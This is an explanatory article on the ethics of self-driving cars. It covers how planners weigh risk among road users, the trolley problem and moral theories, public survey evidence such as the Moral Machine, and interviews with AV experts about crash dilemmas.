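# The ethics of self-driving cars: how the public, engineers and philosophers judge them, and how their views can be combined

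## How does a self-driving car make a decision that matters morally?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle (AV), does all the driving itself, at least within a defined area and set of conditions. Many private cars instead have driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person watches the road and stays responsible. At the end of 2026, Alphabet's Waymo runs robotaxis (taxis with nobody in the driver's seat) in at least 15 US cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported 14 on 2 September, and *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) reported one more opening two weeks later. Tesla has a smaller driverless service in Texas and Florida. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go covered 30 cities by October, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), though the driver's seat may not have been empty in all of them. Pony AI's results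 filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), lists driverless service in Guangzhou and Shenzhen and a trial for invited riders in Zagreb, Croatia.

Driving raises moral questions because it puts other people in danger. A car that passes a cyclist closely instead of waiting saves its passenger a little time but puts the cyclist at greater risk. Human drivers make such choices case by case, mostly by intuition. Developers of self-driving cars have to make them in advance, for every car they put on the road. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) regard this difference as the basic ethical challenge of routine driving.

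### One decision, step by step

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 AV experts what an AV should do in an ordinary situation. The car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. The road has solid double yellow lines, which no vehicle may cross. Ahead, a cyclist is riding at half the car's speed. There is no safe passing zone in view, but the opposite lane is empty.

The car first has to detect the cyclist. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's cars use cameras to read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar (a laser scanner) to measure shapes and distances, and radar, which works through rain or fog, to track speed. Software then turns these signals into a list of things, such as a lane, a double line and a cyclist thirty metres ahead. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of driving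 software, points out that this stage typically passes on little more than a box and a label for each object. The lost detail can matter morally, because if the label is just "cyclist", no later stage can allow for the cyclist being a wobbling child.

Next, the software predicts what everyone else will do. The cyclist will probably ride straight on but might swerve round a pothole, so a good prediction gives the most likely path and a spread of probability around it. The clearest guide to the steps after that is a planner with public code, built at the Technical University of Munich and described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022).

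A motion planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed. This one generates many candidate paths, such as staying behind the cyclist, edging out, or crossing the lines to pass. For each path, it estimates the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The planner puts any path whose risk exceeds a fixed ceiling, the "maximum acceptable risk", in a lower class, which it may use only when the higher class is empty. Within the highest class that contains any paths, a cost function (a formula that scores each path) adds up penalties for risk, lost time, and discomfort such as hard braking. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total, follows it for one time step, and then repeats the process. Overtaking is therefore a series of small choices, and the car can still drop back if the cyclist wobbles.

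A simplified example shows how much the car's choice depends on the formula. Suppose the car has three paths, with the invented costs below, and takes the one with the lowest total.

| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Delay | Discomfort | Total, equal weights | Total, risk counted three times | Total, cyclist's risk left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
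| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 25 | 1 |
| Cross the lines and pass wide | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

With the same road, sensors and predictions, the car makes different choices depending on how risk is weighted. If all the weights are equal, it crosses the lines. If risk counts three times as much, it waits. If the cyclist's risk is left out, it squeezes past, which is by far the worst outcome for the cyclist.

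### Where the moral content enters

The moral choices in that procedure are the weights, the limit on risk, and whose risk is included in the sum. No part of it is an instruction about whom to hit. Each of these choices is an ethical setting, which is a rule or weight in the software that fixes the trade-off between the interests of different road users.

Some research systems make the setting explicit by offering it as a choice. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives a single planner three alternative risk costs. The "egoistic" cost counts the risk that others pose to the car, the "altruistic" cost counts the risk that the car poses to others, and the "collective" cost averages the two. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares an "ethical" mode, which counts everyone's risk, with a "selfish"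 mode, which counts only the car's own. These labels come from researchers, and a commercial planner could behave much like either extreme without anyone at the company having used such words.

Other settings come from public authorities. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that speed limits and rules on safe distances already fix, implicitly, how much risk a society accepts to keep traffic moving. That risk cannot be zero, because a car allowed no chance of a collision could never set off. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019), a review of the ethical and technical literature, treats even the choice of following distance as a way of allocating risk among people.

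A programmer can forbid the car to cross the double yellow lines, and it will then trail the cyclist for as long as the lines last. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* warns that a car with strict rules of this kind may simply stop when two of them conflict. Alternatively, the programmer can treat crossing the lines as one more cost. In the toy example, with equal weights, an extra cost of 2 for crossing brings the wide pass to 7, which is still the lowest total. An extra cost of 4 brings it to 9, and the car waits. Whoever sets that number is deciding how much breaking a traffic law matters, whether or not they think of it that way. The experts in the study by Suryana and colleagues consistently put safety first but thought legal compliance should depend on the context.

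The same planning software runs when a crash is close. If no acceptable path remains, the Munich planner ignores time and comfort and minimises only the risk cost. It estimates harm from speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but does not use age or gender. Who gets hit, if anyone, is a result of this calculation.

Commercial cars have partly moved away from this design. Waymo reports that it has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models that learn from data. An "end-to-end" system goes furthest, using one neural network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. Kapse describes such systems as simple and adaptable but finds that engineers often cannot trace the source of an error or justify what the network did.

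A network like that learns during training how to trade a cyclist's safety against other goals, either from the human driving it imitates or from the rewards and penalties that shape it. Nobody can open the network and point to the weight it puts on the cyclist's safety. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training with rewards and penalties in simulation. A separate program, the Critic, flags bad driving, using criteria that range from safety and obedience to traffic law to how comfortable the braking feels. These are roughly the criteria in the cost function above. The company has also kept an independent layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, so some explicit rules remain. Outsiders have to infer the rest of how the car decides from its behavior.

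### The trolley case and four moral theories

Much of the public argument about AVs began with a thought experiment about a tram. In 1967 the English philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a runaway tram whose driver cannot stop it but can choose between two tracks, one where it will kill five workmen and one where it will kill one. Most people think the driver should steer towards the single workman. Foot compared this with a judge who can stop a riot that would kill five hostages by framing and executing an innocent man. Most people recoil at this, though it would also kill one person to save five, and Foot asked why. Judith Jarvis Thomson named the puzzle "the trolley problem" in 1976, and a large literature followed.

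Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that AVs will almost certainly crash sometimes, even if every sensor and algorithm works perfectly. Goodall also argued that what the car does before certain crashes has a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software. If a human cannot take over in time, a computer controls the car in the moments before the crash. The tram problem then has an equivalent for cars, in which a car that cannot brake in time must hit either a pedestrian or a wall. This is a crash dilemma, a situation in which every available action harms someone and the car's action determines whom.

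Foot's tram case is an imperfect match for self-driving cars. Her driver knows exactly who will die on each track, while a self-driving car has only probabilities. The driver also makes one choice on the spot, whereas a developer sets a policy for a whole fleet long beforehand. Critics add that cars will seldom face such a stark choice. The case has lasted anyway, partly because moral theories that agree about most ordinary driving imply different choices in it. Four of these theories recur in the debate.

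*Consequentialism* is the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, measures outcomes by total well-being. A utilitarian car would overtake the cyclist if the expected benefits to everyone outweighed the expected harms.

*Deontology* is the view that duties and rights limit what anyone may do, even for a better outcome. On this view, the cyclist may have a right not to be put in serious danger to get someone else to a meeting, however many minutes overtaking would save.

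According to *contractualism*, rules are right if those who must live under them could reasonably accept them. A contractualist developer would look for an overtaking rule that both cyclists and passengers could accept.

*Virtue ethics* bases moral judgment on character. Virtue ethicists ask what a considerate and patient driver would do in the situation, and they are wary of any formula meant to give the answer in advance.

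### Trust, trustworthiness and three tests

A car is trustworthy if it deserves people's trust, but people can distrust a safe car or trust an unsafe one. Waymo had tried to show with statistics that its cars are safer than human drivers, but *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that after a few deadly incidents involving pets, the company turned to building trust by publishing more about how its software works. Someone who has had fifty smooth rides will probably trust the car, though fifty rides are too few to reveal a fault that kills once in ten million miles. Surveys of trust are therefore poor evidence of trustworthiness, but trust matters a good deal to whether people will ride in the car at all.

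What would make a car deserve trust? The public, the engineers and regulators, and the philosophers tend to apply different tests.

The public asks whether the car behaves as a decent driver should, and who is responsible when it does not. Someone who sees an AV overtake a cyclist will notice whether it left enough room. If it did not, they will want to know who is to blame, since the car has no driver.

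Engineers and regulators ask whether the remaining risk can be shown to be low. Waymo releases new driving software only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". United Nations guidelines compare a self-driving car with a model of a "competent and careful" human driver, using measures such as the time left before a collision. Suryana and colleagues make the fair criticism that such benchmarks cover emergencies in which everybody gains if the car avoids the crash, but offer little help when a passenger's interests conflict with a cyclist's.

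Philosophers ask whether anyone could justify the car's decision to the people it affects. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) build something close to this test into software. Their method treats the people around the car as having claims on it, which the car must weigh against one another. It does not specify which moral theory should be used to set the weights.

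A car can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a fleet might leave cyclists very little room when overtaking but drive so precisely that it almost never touches one. Its crash record might satisfy an engineer, but the cyclists would still be frightened, and it would be hard to explain to them why saving a passenger a few seconds was worth their fear.

These are only tendencies, and people within each group disagree. In one survey of the public that Suryana and colleagues review, people reasoned from outcomes, while in another they favoured cars that protect their occupants whatever the consequences. Engineers have argued for years over whether cameras alone are enough for safe driving. Philosophers disagree over the four theories, and the test of justification itself leans towards contractualism. A strict consequentialist would say that a car which minimises total harm needs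 no further defence, even to the person it hits.

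## What does the public want a car to do when a crash cannot be avoided?

When a car cannot avoid hitting someone, most people want it to save as many lives as it can. Studies using different methods in several countries have repeatedly found this. People agree much less on other questions. They hesitate when they would be the ones to die, they differ over whether a child should be saved before an old man, and many refuse to rank victims at all if the survey lets them. Two studies from the 2010s founded this field, and much of the later work tests how far their results depended on the way they asked the question.

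### Approving of a sacrifice and buying the car

In the second half of 2015, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), published in *Science* in 2016. They paid participants 25 cents each and recruited them through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, so the sample does not represent the US population.

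In the first survey, 182 people considered a car that could kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated how carmakers should program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median rating was 85, but they were less sure that carmakers would program them this way. In the second survey, only 23% approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians.

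The third survey asked people to imagine themselves in the car. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which put the same questions to AI systems, reproduces one version of the scenario. You and a family member are driving over a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can drive through the barrier into the river, killing you both, or carry on and kill all 20. People still rated the sacrifice as moral, at roughly 60 out of 100 on average. But when Bonnefon and colleagues asked how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them, the median answer was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

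A fourth survey found the same split by asking people to divide 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill the car's own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if all follow a rule, but each person gains a little more by breaking it while others follow it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in every crash dilemma a car must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and that everybody rides and walks equally often. Each year a person has a 1 in a million chance of being the passenger in such a crash and a 10 in a million chance of being one of the pedestrians. A "utilitarian" car kills its passenger, and a "protective" car kills the pedestrians.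 The table gives one buyer's yearly chance of dying in such a crash, per million.

| | Everyone else's car is utilitarian | Everyone else's car is protective |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's car is utilitarian | 1 | 11 |
| The buyer's car is protective | 0 | 10 |

A buyer is slightly safer in a protective car, whatever other people drive. But if everyone buys one for this reason, everyone's risk is 10 in a million instead of 1 in a million.

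Governments often solve such problems by making the rule compulsory, as some do with vaccination before school, but the respondents disliked this idea. In the fifth survey, their average agreement with a law requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint in every scenario, and reached only about 40 out of 100 when an algorithm could save ten lives. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if AVs are much safer than human drivers, a law that makes them utilitarian could cause more deaths than it prevents, because fewer people would switch to them.

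The surveys don't fully support this conclusion. Respondents said they would be reluctant to buy such a car, but they had never seen one for sale, and nobody knows how many would really have refused. The researchers warned that they had measured public opinion when the issue was still very new. The market has also developed differently from what the question assumed. Robotaxi passengers don't buy the car or choose its settings, so any temptation to favour them now lies largely with the company that wants their custom.

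A newer survey suggests that buyers may care less about crash dilemmas when they also consider a car's other features. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a choice experiment in which 1,032 Koreans picked between cars that differed in price, yearly accident probability, who was responsible for an accident, whether the algorithm was personalised, and whether the car protected its driver or a pedestrian. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on its appeal. A lower accident probability made the car substantially more attractive, and so did making the manufacturer or software developer responsible instead of the driver.

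The Korean result does not directly contradict the American one. Its question concerned a driver and a pedestrian, without the ten or twenty lives that made the sacrifice seem compelling in 2015. An average effect near zero can also result from opposite preferences cancelling out, and Kim and colleagues found that male, urban and lower-income respondents leaned more towards protecting the driver. Still, the Korean result is a reason to doubt that the crash setting alone would determine whether the cars sell.

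Evidence also suggests that people are more willing to sacrifice themselves than their buying intentions imply. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put people in Germany in a virtual-reality car and analysed the choices of 189 of them. The car drove at a steady 36 km/h, and participants could only switch between two lanes. In one set of trials, a group of people stood in one lane, the other lane ended in a chasm, and participants had four seconds to choose. They drove into the chasm in 52% of trials when this saved two people, in 63% when it saved four, and in roughly 70% when it saved five, six or seven.

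The averages hide large differences between participants. Some 39% sacrificed themselves every time and 20% never did. Another 17% switched from saving themselves to saving the group once it was large enough, and the rest followed no consistent pattern. Bergmann and colleagues concede that nobody in a headset feels a real threat to their life, and most of the participants were young. The study also recorded what people do as drivers, which may differ from what they would want a car to do when they are passengers.

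### The Moral Machine

The surveys on self-sacrifice varied only one or two things at a time. In June 2016 a group that included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan opened the Moral Machine website to test many more. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Every scenario on the site involves a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The visitor sees two pictures, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. In each, one group of characters dies and the other survives. The visitor clicks on whichever of the two outcomes seems better.

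Each session has 13 scenarios. Two test each of six attributes (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), and the remaining one is completely random. The program draws from 20 characters, including a baby in a pushchair, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, an executive, an athlete, a criminal, a dog and a cat. To test age, it might set two boys against two elderly men, so that the groups match in size and sex. To test number, it puts the same characters on both sides and adds more to one side.

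The program then randomises three more attributes: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is inside the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. These settings can combine in 18 ways, and there are about 1.4 million combinations of characters, so the program can generate some 26 million scenarios.

Because the attributes vary at random, the researchers could estimate the influence of each one separately. Their measure, the average marginal component effect, is the probability that respondents spare a group with some attribute minus the probability that they spare a group with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. If respondents spare the larger group in 75% of cases and the smaller group in 25%, the effect of group size is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. An effect of 0 would mean that size made no difference, and an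 effect of 1 would mean that respondents always spared the larger group.

The effect of age was 0.49, which means people spared the young about three times in four when choosing between young and old. The preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were stronger. The preference for people crossing legally over jaywalkers ranked just below age, followed by higher over lower status, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest of the nine was the preference for the car to stay on course, at 0.06, which means people chose that outcome about 53% of the time and swerving about 47%.

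The order of these effects depends partly on how the scenarios were designed. A scenario about gender always compared men with women, and one about age always compared younger people with older people. Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that if they had included, in equal proportion, scenarios with similar groups on both sides, the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status would have been about half as large. The effects of law, of being a passenger and of staying on course would have been larger, and the effect of numbers would have stayed the same. Numbers would then matter about twice as much as age.

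Experiments with virtual driving support the preference for saving more lives. In the German study by Bergmann and colleagues, participants steered towards a single person rather than a group in 95.4% of trials. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, found the same tendency in a related experiment at Osnabrück, where other features of the victims had only a limited influence. The virtual-driving evidence on age is less uniform, because Bergmann and colleagues found a strong effect. About 90% of their participants spared a child over an adult or an elderly person, and 72% spared an adult over an elderly person. They also gave some weight to how badly a victim was likely to be hurt. When one of two adults was kneeling, with his head nearer the height of the car, 62% spared him.

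### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They calculated the nine effects for each country and grouped the countries with the most similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

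Respondents' preferences for sparing the young over the old, and people of higher status over those of lower status, were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also stood out for a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women and fit people. All three clusters shared a moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally and a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

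*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives the Moral Machine scores for four countries. The scores run from 0, for the country with the weakest preference among the 117 ranked, to 1, for the country with the strongest.

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
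| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that its preference for saving more people was the weakest in the ranking, not that Japanese respondents were indifferent to the number of deaths.

Some of the variation follows known differences between societies. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger number of people. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for elders. Respondents from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers, and those from countries with more economic inequality treated executives and homeless people less equally. These are correlations, and Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the causes.

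All these comparisons rest on people who chose to visit the site, and they may not represent the wider public. About 70% of participants were male, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues replied that respondents' answers correlate with independent measures of culture and economics, which would be unlikely if the answers were random. They also found that only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much when they reweighted their US respondents to match the census by age, sex, income and education. Finally, they argued that their sample resembles the people most likely to adopt self-driving cars early.

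The reweighting helps, but it assumes that a sixty-year-old woman who visits a website about fatal crashes thinks like one who does not, and the researchers used it to check only one country. The argument about early adopters is weaker. It might help predict sales, but a self-driving car can also hit people who will never ride in one, and their views matter just as much. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, and hope that governments will hold their own consultations.

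### When people can decline to choose between victims

A more damaging criticism is that the Moral Machine has no option to treat the two groups in a crash equally, so somebody who thinks that a car should ignore age cannot say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people have that option. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population, and randomly assigned half of them to choose between two groups, as on the website. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

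In the half with two options, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. For example, 87.7% said that the car should save women over men. In the half with three options, 97.9% wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80% wanted the same for children and the elderly. Equal treatment was the top choice on everything except numbers, where most people still wanted the car to save the larger group. In a further study of 993 Americans, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered age, gender and status.

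Bigman and Gray also imagine that the website had asked people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) similarly objects that respondents may be expressing personal desires and prejudices, whereas a designer needs to know what equality and justice require.

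Awad and colleagues published a reply to Bigman and Gray in the same journal, with two main arguments. The first is that the wording favoured equal treatment, because the options to save one group mentioned killing the other, while the option to treat both equally did not mention killing. One could describe the same policy as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in another study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions. It remained high on gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but on lawfulness 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law.

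The second argument is that people could express a belief in equality on the Moral Machine after all. Anyone who thought age irrelevant could ignore it when choosing, and if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared. But it would have disappeared only if nearly everyone had ignored age. Suppose that half of the respondents always save the young and the other half ignore age, and so save the young half the time. The young then survive in 75% of cases and the old in 25%, which gives an effect of 0.50. The effect of 0.49 that Awad and colleagues found is therefore compatible with half the public wanting cars to ignore age completely.

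The reply also contained new data that address the dispute more directly. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine attributes, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The sliders began at positions estimated from each person's earlier choices, and 585,531 people, more than 99% of those who saw the sliders, moved at least one. Equal treatment was the most common position for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying on course, but not for species, numbers, age or lawfulness. The only clear reversal was on status, where people's choices had favoured executives over the homeless but the most common slider position was equal treatment.

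The evidence on status supports the worry about prejudice, and Awad and colleagues accept that the original choices may have revealed an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on. Both sides' data suggest that people who are able to ask for equal treatment do not want cars to discriminate by gender or fitness either. The question of age remains unsettled. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted equal treatment, while the slider users leaned clearly towards the young. However, the slider users had just chosen between victims in 13 scenarios, and the sliders' starting positions may have influenced them. This matters in practice because German guidelines forbid distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will face a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

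### Chance, inaction and fault

Even if people want the car to ignore who the victims are, it still needs a rule for deciding what to do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" mixes up this rule with impartiality, which only limits what the car may consider. Several rules are impartial. If a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, it could choose at random, alternate from one crash to the next, or stay on course. Staying on course would kill the woman because she is in the way, regardless of her gender.

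Paulo and colleagues tested these three rules in dilemmas about age, gender and status. People again mainly preferred impartiality, and staying on course was the impartial rule they found most attractive. The researchers suspect that people in earlier studies liked random choice mainly because it was the only impartial option. But none of the rules works in every case. If a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and can save either one by swerving, staying on course kills both. It would make more sense for the car to rule out the needless second death first, and then choose at random which of the two to save.

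In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Rafiee presented members of the Australian public with six crash dilemmas and explained the legal position in each. Rafiee left out scenarios about age, gender and animals as either discriminatory or too easy. In every case, respondents could choose an "objective decision system", which would consider all the justifiable outcomes and pick one at random. This was the most popular answer in five of the six cases. In the other, most respondents chose to have the car severely injure a motorcyclist wearing full protective gear rather than kill either its passenger or another rider without a helmet.

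Rafiee reports no sample size or percentages, so we don't know how much more popular random choice was than the other options. Respondents were also promised that the system would pick only among justifiable outcomes, which may have made random choice more appealing than a bare coin toss. Paulo and colleagues' finding about inaction is hard to compare with Rafiee's result, because staying on course in Rafiee's scenarios meant hitting particular people whose legal position the respondents knew.

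The legal information seems to have mattered. When Rafiee set the random option aside, respondents preferred to protect innocent outsiders. In one scenario, five pedestrians were crossing illegally, and the car could avoid them only by swerving into a cyclist who had done nothing wrong. Respondents favoured protecting the cyclist, even if several pedestrians might die. In another, the brakes failed on a mountain road, and the car could either go over a cliff with its passenger or swerve into a bystander. Respondents favoured protecting the bystander. In the American surveys of 2015, by contrast, only 23% approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian. But the cases differ in more than the law, since the Australian car had to swerve to hit the bystander.

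German participants in virtual reality behaved quite differently. Bergmann and colleagues had them drive towards a group of adults on a one-lane street, where they could save the group only by mounting the pavement and hitting one person there. About 85% did so to save two people, and about 92% to save three or more. Only 2.6% never drove onto the pavement. The person there had good reason to expect to be safe, but this hardly affected participants' choices.

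The two studies are consistent if people care about fault only when somebody is clearly at fault. Rafiee's respondents knew that the five pedestrians had broken the law, whereas the people in the German street had simply appeared in front of the car. Bergmann and colleagues call for experiments in which the people on the road are plainly careless or malicious. Until then, the public's preference for saving the larger number is well established only for victims who are equally innocent.

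## What do the people who build and regulate the cars think?

AV experts, the people who design, test, deploy or regulate the cars, often want to save the larger number of lives too, but many hedge when an interviewer presses them. Some would rather have the car follow the traffic rules, or protect people who never chose to get into it, and quite a few doubt that they should be deciding at all.

The main evidence comes from interviews with 46 experts, which researchers at the University of Basel conducted between March 2022 and July 2023. Thirty-three had worked directly on AVs, for example by writing motion-planning software, testing cars on public roads or running a company. Ten had related experience, such as traffic control, and three were regulators, in Switzerland, the EU and a US state. The researchers picked people for their expertise and found others through them, so the sample does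 not represent the industry. Twenty-four worked in Switzerland and most of the others elsewhere in the West. Engineers in China, where Baidu and Pony AI run large fleets, might answer quite differently.

### Two crashes with changing details

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) asked the experts about two imaginary crashes. In the first, an AV comes round a blind bend where two pedestrians are in the road, and it must hit one of them. The interviewers gave no other details about the pedestrians and asked what the expert would want to know before programming the car's response. This avoids a weakness of the Moral Machine, which specified attributes such as age and status and so suggested to visitors that these might matter.

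In the second crash, a boulder falls in front of a fast-moving car. The car can either hit the boulder, killing the occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian.

Once an expert had answered, the interviewer gently tried to change their mind by altering the details. If the expert wanted the car to hit the boulder, the interviewer might say that the car now had several people inside. Other changes made a pedestrian younger or pregnant, or put one on the wrong side of the road.

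| Response to the changed details | Experts |
|---|---|
| Kept their view on both crashes | 13 |
| Wavered, without committing to a new view | 11 |
| Changed their view on both crashes | 8 |
| Changed their view on the two pedestrians only | 6 |
| Changed their view on the boulder only | 2 |
| Avoided the question | 6 |

The 13 experts who never changed their position were not necessarily the most principled, because the interviewers improvised their challenges. An expert who kept the same position when challenged with one extra passenger might have changed it for ten. Milford and colleagues accept that they therefore cannot rank the experts' principles.

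In one of the six "evasive" answers, an expert kept insisting that the car might brake in time, which does avoid the question. But another expert objected that a car never has only two options and should decide by distributing risk according to several principles. That is roughly how the Munich planner works, so it seems harsh to call this answer evasive.

### Numbers, rules and accepted risk

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives, the most common reason given for changing or keeping a view. Some wanted fewer deaths. One would probably save a thousand people over one, and saw no strong reason not to save two over one. Others argued on practical grounds that the car should give a group more room than one person, because a group's movements are harder to predict.

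The figure of 17 probably overstates the support for counting lives. About half of the remarks that Milford and colleagues quote on this theme come from people who leaned towards counting lives but would not commit to it. One comes from an expert who argued the opposite, pointing out that doctors may not kill a healthy person to save ten others with the organs.

Ten experts put the rules of the road first. One reasoned that roads are for cars and pavements are for pedestrians, so the car should hit the boulder even if several passengers die. Another worried that a programmer who lets the car leave its lane in one situation has to list all the other exceptions, and "you'll soon run out of lists". But one expert rejected the idea that a pedestrian can be on the wrong side of the road, because it takes public space away from the public.

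Ten experts, some of whom also appear in the other groups, asked who had taken on the risk. Eight of them stood by their view on the boulder because, they argued, the occupant had decided to travel by car and the pedestrian had made no such decision. Rafiee's Australian respondents tended to agree, but the German participants in virtual reality did not.

The argument from accepted risk is strong for an adult who could have walked. One expert extended it to children, arguing that their parents had accepted the danger for them, but it is much weaker in that case. It also leaves out passengers who have switched from driving themselves to a safer robotaxi. They have already reduced the danger to pedestrians, and it is odd to say that they owe pedestrians more as a result.

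Two smaller groups of experts held views that would be hard to defend in public. Five cared about the victims' character or value to society, and one would save Nelson Mandela over Charles Manson. No car can detect either quality, and the surveys in the previous section suggest that most people do not want cars to judge a person's worth. Three experts wanted the car to protect its occupants in every case, and one had heard from several companies that the people inside must survive. Few companies would want to announce such a policy, since reports in 2016 that Mercedes-Benz would put occupants first drew heavy criticism.

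### Does the car decide, or its designers?

The Basel team also asked the experts whether a car making a life-or-death choice differs from a human driver making one. *'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2025) reports that 16 of the 46 did not think the car decides anything. They attributed its behaviour to outside sources, mostly its designers but also its training data. One compared the car to a lion, which can kill you without anyone calling it immoral.

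Other experts did see the car as making decisions, but disliked how it would make them. Some objected that it would lack gut feeling and empathy. One could hardly imagine a machine with a moral compass and found the idea "just weird". Several were uneasy that every AV would make the same choice, whereas human drivers vary. Another expert welcomed the uniformity, because writing the code would force people to state their principles.

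Milford and colleagues doubt that any trained ethicist would value variation for its own sake. A better reason to worry about uniformity is that it could put the same people at extra risk everywhere. If every car steered away from groups and towards individuals, because individuals are easier to predict, people who walk alone would be in more danger on every street, with no differences between drivers to even out the risk.

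Six experts worried that nobody could trace why a car had acted as it did. Even some experts who liked the idea of machines deciding would accept it only if they could follow the reasons. The researchers see a paradox in blaming designers for decisions that nobody can trace. But a dog's owner is responsible for a bite even if the owner cannot explain it, and a company can be responsible for a neural network in the same way. The difficulty is practical, because engineers cannot easily correct a preference they cannot find in the network.

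The experts who preferred the machine thought that people in an emergency react rather than decide. They said that a car has more information and never gets tired, but admitted that the cars of the time were not yet good enough. One pointed out that persuading every driver in an area to slow down near a school could take 40 years, while an AV operator could update its whole fleet overnight.

Others thought the same difference was a reason to judge AVs more strictly. One said that if a developer has planned the car's response in advance, "there is intent behind it", and another thought that AVs should therefore meet a higher standard than people. This is also a reply to an expert in the occupants-first group, who had argued that nobody blames a driver for swerving to save himself. People forgive the driver partly because he had no time to think, whereas a developer has years to decide how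 the car should respond.

### Who should carry the burden?

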